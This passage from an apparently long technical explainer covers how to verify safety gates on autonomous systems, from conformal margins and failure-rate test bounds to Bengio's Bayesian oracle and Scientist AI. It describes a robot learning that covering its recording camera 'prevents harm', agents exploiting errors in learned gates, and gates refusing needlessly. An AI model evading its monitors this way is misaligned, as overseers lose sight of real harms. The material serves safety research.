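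The researchers measured a margin of about 0.54 m using a pedestrian who did not react to the car. The car then drove close enough to make the pedestrian move further than the margin allowed, and the share of runs in which the margin contained the path fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after every change of plan also failed in the early rounds, because each margin reflected the previous plan, and worked only once the plan had stopped changing. These failures remove the basis for the 90% guarantee, although they are not collisions, since the unpredicted movement was mostly away from the car.

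*Robust conformal prediction* adds an allowance for how far the distribution could shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate the next margin from the current margin r and the margin q measured in the latest runs:

**next margin = q + κ × |next margin − r|**

Here κ is an upper limit on how much further others can stray from their predicted paths for each metre by which the margin changes. In a drone test, the starting margin was 8 m, the measured margin was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore 3.82 m, because 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82) = 3.82. After several more rounds it was about 1 m. In the pedestrian test, this method kept coverage at its 90% target throughout and settled at a margin of about 0.78 m.

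The drone test is weaker evidence of safety. No drone collided under any of the four methods compared, because the other drones had also learned to avoid collisions. The margins did settle with a κ of 0.6, but the proof that they will do so requires κ to be below 1/3.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds the same kind of allowance to control barrier functions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the approach to groups of agents.

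The designer has to supply κ and a first margin that is already safe. If the true κ in the drone test had been 0.8, the next margin should have been 4.28 m, and 3.82 m would have been too small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest that designers can estimate the limits behind κ from data, but the true limits may be larger than the estimates, as with the sampled estimates for barrier functions.

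For some reactions, no such limit exists. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait if a car is doing 30 km/h and step out if it is doing 29. An arbitrarily small change in the car's speed can put the pedestrian several metres from where the predictor expected.

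## How much testing a very low failure rate requires

Even if a developer's test hazards match the ones a gate will meet in use, it takes a great many of them to show that the gate rarely fails. Suppose the gate's true miss rate is p and the hazards are independent. The probability that it stops all n hazards in a test is then (1 − p)^n. If this probability is below 5%, a perfect test result rules out that miss rate with 95% confidence. Setting it equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

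**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p**

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This *zero-failure bound* explains why n harm-free cases limit the rate of harm to about 3/n, and why 95% confidence in a miss rate below 0.001 takes about 3,000 hazards. If the gate misses even one hazard, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4,700 hazards instead.

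Similar hazards provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 3,000 hazards come from 300 scenes, ten from each, and the gate always stops or misses all ten together, they provide only as much evidence as 300 independent hazards. The limit on the miss rate is then 1%.

### What protective systems have to achieve

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safeguard's level depends on its average probability of failing when needed if it seldom has to act, and on its dangerous failures per hour if it acts often or continuously. The instrument maker PR electronics publishes the ranges shown here. The zero-failure bound gives the amount of testing needed to show that a system is below the top of each range.

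| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

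The ranges for failure on demand apply to safeguards that act at most once a year, as Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, explains. For such a safeguard, a 5% miss rate falls in the range for SIL 1, the least demanding level. But the delivery robot faces 20 hazards a day, so the same miss rate gives about 0.04 misses per hour. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, this is about 4,000 times the highest hourly rate that SIL 1 allows. To qualify, the gate would have to miss fewer than one hazard in 83,000, and showing this would take about 250,000 test hazards without a miss.

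The standard also regulates how engineers design and check a system, so a good test result alone is not enough to qualify a system for a SIL. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but also recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### One failure in a billion hours

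*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an even stricter requirement for civil aviation of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable that the requirement excludes software faults.

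By the zero-failure bound, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with one copy. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect. After t hours without a failure, the probability of going another s hours without one is

**t / (t + s)**

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

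*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers whether faster testing could help meet a target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second and is tested at its normal speed would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take an average of 114 years. For a system that receives one input a day, the average is only 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. Some gates, such as one that checks only large payments, may be more like this second system. But the tester also has to find out whether each decision was right, which can take far longer than running the test.

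Developers cannot reliably avoid long tests by combining several programs and multiplying their failure rates, because this assumes that the programs fail independently, which is a poor assumption for software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Suppose three programs vote, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But if a shared weakness makes two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

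### Testing cars by driving them

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

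This is the best case. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND put the distance needed to show a 20% improvement over human drivers at 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the improved cars about 43, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

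*Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes such estimates for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little with 43 deaths, and the 275-million-mile figure doesn't use a normal distribution. Testing injury rates takes far fewer miles. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the system matches the human rate.

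### Why fixing failures does not shorten the test

In practice, after a failure, developers repair the software or retrain the network and test again. *Reliability growth* models use the times between failures to predict how reliable the latest version is.

In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

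Butler and Finelli extended one such trend to the aviation target. Six repairs had cut the failure rate of the program they studied from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. According to the fitted curve, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except a long failure-free run after the repair. The problem is probably worse for a learned gate, since retraining can change its decisions on any input, including harmful actions it used to block.

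### Starting from prior evidence

The calculations so far assume that nobody knows anything about the system before testing it. *Bayesian inference* lets an assessor start with a prior distribution over possible failure rates and update it with test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who chooses a prior for convenience may be adding assumptions that the evidence doesn't support.

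*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a version in which the assessor states the lowest feasible failure rate and a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

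If the test produces no failures, the worst prior puts all its probability on two values. A system that met its goal fails at exactly the rate ε, and one that didn't is only just worse than p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. These two are the hardest to tell apart. After n failure-free trials,

**confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]**

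Suppose a gate's developer aimed for a miss rate of 0.0001, and an assessor wants 95% confidence that the actual rate is at most 0.001.

| Confidence before testing that the gate met its goal | Hazards needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |

The zero-failure bound requires 2,995 hazards for 95% confidence, which means that a gate with a miss rate above 0.001 would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The Bayesian figure is instead the probability that this gate's miss rate is at most 0.001.

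Prior evidence greatly reduces the testing needed, but not enough to make testing practical for the aviation target of less than one failure in a billion hours. An assessor who is already 90% sure that a system fails less than once in 10 billion hours still needs about 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% sure that it meets the target.

A single miss can also undo most of the benefit. Suppose the assessor starts with 80% confidence that the gate meets its goal and considers one miss in a million hazards the lowest feasible rate. If the gate misses one of the 1,730 hazards, the guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to about 2%. After a miss, the worst prior is one in which a gate that meets its goal almost never misses, so the miss is strong evidence that this gate doesn't meet it.

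The method's result is only as sound as the assessor's reasons for the initial confidence. Verifying a simple braking system could justify 90% confidence, but it is hard to see what would justify the same confidence in an untested neural network. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends basing the initial confidence on a separate safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means.

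Evidence from one setting can help in assessing another if the assessor has reason to think the new setting is no more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle completes 200 scenarios in a new setting without failure. The confidence is 84% without earlier evidence and about 90% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting. More evidence from the old setting would add little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much it can count.

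### Learning from large fleets

A million robots operating continuously would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. Large fleets can therefore measure failure rates that no test programme could, but they expose people to the risk while the evidence is being collected.

An operator can limit this exposure by starting with a small fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, a method by Bishop and colleagues in which each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about the next. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how long that next period can be. After a million failure-free hours, the chance of another 53,000 without a failure is 95%. The operator could expand the fleet in steps of this size, provided the software and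 the conditions stay the same.

A system with a good record can suddenly fail widely if all its copies share a fault. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell system's telephone switches in the US reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A million robots with the same gate provide a million times the operating hours of one robot, but they could all miss the same hazard the first time it snows.

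### What one driverless fleet has shown

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts here are calculated from the differences it publishes between the two.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
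| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The human figures come from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. The company leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, but it does not adjust the other two outcomes for underreporting. Crashes count regardless of fault.

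These differences are much too large to be due to chance, but estimates based on fewer crashes are less precise. If we treat the human figure as exact, three serious crashes are compatible with a reduction of between about 85% and 99%.

The results also vary by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 12 crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 241 expected for human drivers. They had 34 front-to-rear crashes of this severity, compared with 57 expected. The differences for head-on crashes (9 compared with 13 expected) and secondary crashes (19 compared with 30 expected) were not statistically significant.

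Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would still fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo also has too few freeway miles to compare its freeway driving with theirs.

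The comparison can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. It also combines many software versions, so it is weaker evidence about the latest one. But TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

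Crash counts describe the whole car, so they don't give the miss rate of any gate inside it. To estimate that rate, an analyst has to judge whether the action proposed in each logged decision was a hazard. Salako and Muhammad note that when the gate has made the car brake, the analyst has to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't.

They give an example of a log with 50,000 decisions, two missed hazards and two false alarms. If only 100 of the proposed actions were hazards, the miss rate is 2%, even though there were only two misses in the whole log. Some logs record that a failure happened but not which kind. Salako and Muhammad found that even trying to use such logs cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

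### Making rare failures common in a simulator

Simulators let developers test software in fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had involved human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal new kinds of harm that only a driverless car would cause, such as pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

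*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose one trip in 100,000 meets black ice, and the gate fails on a tenth of those trips, so the failure rate is one in a million. Ordinary simulation would take about 100 million trips to produce 100 failures. If the tester puts ice on half of the simulated trips, about 2,000 trips are enough. The tester then multiplies each failure by the real frequency of ice divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The 100 failures add up to 0.002 in 2,000 trips, or one in a million.

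The tester has to know how common ice is. If it is ten times as common as the tester assumed, the estimated failure rate is ten times too low. The method also concentrates on dangers the tester has thought of. If low sun blinds the camera on one other trip in every 100,000, this failure would probably not appear in the 2,000 simulated trips, and the estimate would look just as precise without it.

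*Splitting* divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose a tenth of simulated trips bring the car within 10 m of a pedestrian, a tenth of those bring it within 8 m, and so on for six steps, ending in a collision. The tester starts new simulations from the trips that reached each step, then multiplies the six proportions to estimate the collision rate. With 1,000 simulations per step, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate in the ideal case. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million trips for the same precision. Splitting works only if failures develop through the chosen steps. If the gate suddenly stops detecting a pedestrian 10 m away, the car can hit the pedestrian even though the situation looked no more dangerous than thousands of others.

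*Adaptive stress testing* uses an optimiser, often based on reinforcement learning, to search for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. It is a good way to find faults before they cause an accident, and any failure it finds proves that the failure rate is above zero. But it can't set an upper limit on the rate when it finds no failures, because the search may have missed some.

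### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so developers can count them in real traffic and use the trend to estimate how often accidents will happen. Suppose a fleet of cars records 10,000 approaches within 4 m of a pedestrian, 1,000 within 3 m and 100 within 2 m. If the count keeps falling tenfold with each metre, the developer should expect ten approaches within 1 m and one collision.

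Estimating collisions from near misses assumes that both have the same causes. If the cars also fail to detect ten pedestrians in dark clothing and hit them, the counts at 3 m and 4 m barely change, but the number of collisions rises from one to eleven. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software often fails because of a particular combination of events, not because some measurable stress has become too great. In such cases, we can learn little about the failures from a smooth trend in the stress.

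Developers can also track how often human test drivers have to take over from an autonomous car. Zhao and colleagues think that extrapolating this trend can help developers plan their work but shouldn't be used to support safety claims. Choosing a better curve doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can compare prediction models only at failure rates high enough to observe, and that the model that is most accurate at those rates may not be the most accurate at much lower ones.

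## Refusing what any plausible model calls dangerous

Several models can fit the same test record and still make different predictions about failures too rare to appear in it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gate that assigns a probability to each model of how the world works, rather than choosing one, and refuses an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently credible model.

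### The worst credible theory and the average

The gate starts with a prior probability for each theory. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each theory's probability by the observation's probability under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the *posterior* probabilities.

Suppose the robot that has to move the desk lamp has three theories about the lamp's cord:

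| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that moving the lamp breaks the pitcher |
|---|---|---|
| The cord is free | 90% | 0.1% |
| The cord is resting against the pitcher | 8% | 1% |
| The cord is caught around the handle | 2% | 60% |

The posterior-weighted average chance of breaking the pitcher is about 1.4%, so a gate with a 2% limit on this average would let the robot move the lamp. A gate that instead uses the highest estimate from the three theories, 60%, would refuse.

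If the posterior probabilities are right, the average forecast is the correct number to compare with a threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be. But those probabilities depend partly on priors that somebody chose. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the member with the correct theory is in the minority, the committee's average forecast can be much too low, but its highest forecast can't be lower than the correct one.

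The gate needs a rule for which theories count as credible. If it used the highest forecast of harm from any conceivable theory, it would refuse everything, because for any action, some absurd theory predicts disaster.

### When observations are independent

The simpler of the paper's two main results assumes that observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories predict the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate.

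For each action, the gate multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory. It then uses the probability of harm from the theory with the largest product. In the lamp example, this is the theory that the cord is caught, with a product of 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, so the gate uses 60%.

After enough observations, the true theory has the highest posterior. If the gate selects a different theory, that theory has a lower posterior, but its posterior times its probability of harm is at least as large, so it must assign harm a higher probability than the true theory does. From then on, the gate therefore never underestimates the probability of harm.

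The theorem doesn't show how many observations are enough. Its assumption of independence is also unrealistic for most agents, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

### When the agent's actions affect the data

Without independence, the true theory's posterior may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Let W be 1 divided by that posterior. Suppose the kitchen floor is wet on half of all mornings, but under a rival theory the chance is 80%. Both theories have a prior of 1/2, so W starts at 2. A wet morning lowers the true theory's posterior to 38% and raises W to 2.6. A dry morning raises the posterior to 71% and lowers W to 1.4. Each happens half the time, so the average of W is still 2.

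Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never rises a *supermartingale*, and W always has this property. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If W had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and make a profit on average. That is impossible if the expected price never rises. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ,

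**posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior, at every step**

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails at any point, not a miss rate.

To decide which theories are credible, the gate ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is in this *credible set*. The true theory therefore stays in the set at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

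**α < δ × prior of the true theory**

As long as it does, the highest probability of harm in the set is at least as high as the true one.

With α = 0.01, the gate keeps all three theories about the lamp cord and refuses the action. With α = 0.05, it drops the caught-cord theory, whose 2% weight is less than 5% of the total. The highest remaining probability of harm is 1%, so the gate accepts the action. That 1% is lower than the 1.4% from averaging, so a credible set with a large α can be less cautious than an average.

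The guarantee covers every step and every possible action at once, so a planner can't break it by searching through thousands of candidates, provided that the gate calculates the probabilities exactly. Such a search could break a conformal guarantee.

The drawback is that α has to be very small. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, it must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The gate then has to take into account theories with odds of 20,000 to 1 against them. Suppose a robot spills something on 1% of its trips, and the rate under a rival theory is 2%. Even if every other theory has already been ruled out, it takes about 3,200 trips to make the rival improbable enough to drop.

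The number of trips grows slowly with the number of theories. With 2^100 theories, there would be about 23,000 trips, but no computer could go through 2^100 theories one at a time.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, chosen at random. An arm's average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and individual payouts vary randomly around that average. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists is a theory.

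If a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers arms with high expected payouts, which are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it ends harmlessly if the gate refuses all ten arms. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each gate and tried several limits on the probability of an explosion per step.

| Probability of explosion that the gate uses | Result |
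|---|---|
| The true one, which a real gate would not know | Almost no explosions with strict limits, many with a limit of 0.1 |
| The average over all theories | No explosions with strict limits, frequent ones with looser limits, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
| The highest in the credible set, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because the gate refused almost everything |
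| The highest in the credible set, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because the gate rarely refused |
| The highest in the credible set, α in between | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| From the rule for independent data | About as cautious as the credible set with a low α |

Even the gate that used the true probability of harm often failed with a limit of 0.1. If every step has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per step.

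For this problem, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024, and a 95% guarantee requires an α of 0.00005. At that value, all 1,024 theories are credible at the first step. Under one of them, every feature yields reward, which makes most arms look too dangerous to try, so the agent collects little of the evidence that would rule out that theory. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much the guarantee restricts the agent than of any advantage over averaging.

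The researchers also checked how often the highest probability of harm in the credible set was at least the true probability. With a large α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for arms that were not very dangerous. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the gate's estimate was usually too low.

### What the guarantee assumes

This approach requires the true theory to be among the candidates. If it isn't, and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations overall, which can still be wrong about harm. For example, if none of a household robot's theories distinguishes wet floors from dry ones, even the best of them will underestimate the risk on wet floors. Using the credible theory that predicts the most harm doesn't help much when all the theories leave out the same factor.

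The gate must also compute the posterior and search for the worst credible theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do both quickly, but list this as an open problem. An ensemble of five critics is a rough substitute, although a theory with a posterior of 1 in 20,000 would hardly ever be among the five. Learned estimates have errors that an agent may learn to exploit, and nobody knows how to correct for them conservatively. A full theory of a robot's surroundings may be too large to handle, so the researchers hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

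Someone also has to specify what counts as harm. An instruction such as "don't damage anything" is ambiguous, and the gate could treat each interpretation as a separate theory. Another of the paper's open problems is how to turn such instructions into something whose probability can be computed.

A subtler problem is that the gate learns from *records* of harm. Suppose a camera records a robot's spills. One theory predicts when spills happen, and another predicts when the camera records them. As long as the camera works, both theories fit the data equally well. If the robot covers the camera and then spills something, the camera records no spill, which is evidence for the second theory. The gate would then learn that covering the camera prevents harm.

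The credible set offers some protection. If α is small enough, it very likely contains both theories until the camera first fails. If covering the camera also counts as harm under the theory about real spills, the gate can refuse the first attempt to cover it. If that attempt succeeds, the gate may not be able to refuse later ones.

Finally, the guarantee does not limit unnecessary refusals. If an action is dangerous under one credible theory, the agent never tries it and may never find out that the theory is wrong. Bengio and colleagues think a mentor could help, an idea they take from Cohen and Hutter's 2020 work on pessimistic agents, which plan for the worst of their credible theories. If a human mentor carries the pitcher past the lamp a hundred times, the robot gets evidence against the theories that predict an accident, without taking the risk itself.

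### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The Bayesian gate belongs to a wider research programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which states are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions or policies against both. A reachability gate fits this description, with equations of motion as its world model. The programme aims to provide similar guarantees for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

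The main objection is that no such world model exists for the dangers people worry about most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but this proved nothing about the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so eliminating every bug would still leave about 80% of the risk.

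In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that even with a proof based on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time examining specific threats directly.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model needn't be exact as long as its errors are on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Reachability analysis takes the same approach when it allows for wet brakes, and both lead to unnecessary refusals.

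The debate over DNA synthesis shows how much useful work this kind of refusal could block. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the virus if one could. That would be much easier to calculate, though Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The check would also block some useful gene therapies.

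For some rules, unnecessary refusals are unavoidable even in principle. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers gates on the output of a language model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a gate can block everything forbidden and allow everything else only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rule. If no such algorithm exists, a gate that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't establish how often this would matter in practice.

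Dickson also accuses the programme of promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can instead cap the probability of harm. That is a fair correction, but the probability still has to come from a model that people have reason to trust.

Ammann agrees that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on how individual people behave, but recommends it for systems such as power grids and supply chains. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many important problems are understood well enough for the approach to work. One commenter on Ammann's post called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

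The programme's best-known public funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since narrowed its plans. It had invited teams to develop a general-purpose system of this kind, but reports that it stopped the selection before choosing a team (ARIA, 2025). According to its revised programme thesis, it now funds tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified results, and its programme page lists cybersecurity as the main application. Proofs are more promising in this area because a program's code already precisely describes much of what engineers need to verify.

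### Scientist AI as a gate

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, is developing a learned predictor called Scientist AI. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes its immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. This is meant to prevent the predictor from developing goals of its own, such as letting a harmful plan through.

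The gate refuses an action if the predicted log-odds of harm from acting exceed those from doing nothing by too much. A rise in risk from 1% to 2% and a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% both increase the log-odds by about 0.7, although the first adds 100 times as much expected harm. The odds come from a single estimate that approximates an average over explanations, rather than from the worst theory in a credible set. This makes the design closer to the averaging gate in the bandit experiment, though the paper also recommends safety margins for approximation errors.

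The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose probability of causing a specified serious harm, even behind the gate, is above a chosen threshold:

**probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R**

The researchers group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

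The researchers argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false predictions, which a predictor is unlikely to make by chance. They argue that C is small because training does not reward such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but the bound is only as reliable as the values used for C and R. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

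Even a very small C × R would not limit the gate's miss rate. The theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or show whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. A predictor with no hidden goals could still fail to detect the cord around the pitcher.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises another question about the plan. If a gate has to be as capable as the agent it checks, why not use the gate's AI and drop the untrusted agent? One answer is that a predictor doesn't act by itself, so something still has to propose actions. But a gate that capable would probably cost about as much to run as the agent.

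### Checking a predictor against itself

A Bayesian predictor should give the same probability whether it estimates it directly or calculates it from the possible explanations. Suppose a predictor gives a 20% chance that the cord is caught, a 60% chance of breaking the pitcher if it is, and a 1% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of breaking the pitcher should be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 1% = 12.8%. If the predictor's direct estimate is 5%, a gate with a 10% limit will accept the action when it uses that estimate and refuse it when it uses the calculated one.

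*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current language models for this kind of inconsistency. None of them had LawZero's training, so the results don't show how well Scientist AI works. Each model had to infer something hidden, such as which fault a machine had, from a short set of records. The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed from their own step-by-step calculations by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The gap for the least consistent, Claude Haiku 5.5, was equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%.

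Some of the inconsistency came from the wording of the questions, and averaging several answers would reduce it. But four models kept making errors however Potash phrased the question. Models that reasoned at greater length were no more consistent.

The check could still be useful for a gate because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. When a model's two answers were far apart, its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they nearly agreed. A gate could therefore refuse an action, or refer it to a person, whenever the gap is large. But two answers can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both omit the same hazard. Potash's questions also all had true answers between 10% and 90%, far above the probabilities that matter for catastrophic harm.

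## Learned gates on language-model agents

Language-model agents edit files, run commands and send messages, and companies already use learned gates to decide which of these actions go through. Proofs about many individual programs are easier than proofs about a robot in a kitchen, because every operation on a computer has an exact definition. But a verified bound on an agent's actions needs a compact state, known dynamics and a precise failure set, and usually none of these is available when an agent works on somebody's computer.

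### Why a proof is hard to get

The cart's state was two numbers, but the danger of a software agent's next step can depend on everything that has happened so far. *PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this risk "non-Markovian", meaning that the latest observation isn't enough to judge it. Deleting a folder may be fine if the user asked for it 40 messages ago, but harmful if the user has since changed their mind. The gate therefore has to judge the whole record of messages, commands and results, and no grid could store a safety value for every possible record.

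The environment's dynamics are also hard to model. An operating system deletes a file predictably, but the consequences depend on which other programs and people needed the file, and nobody has a model of all of them.

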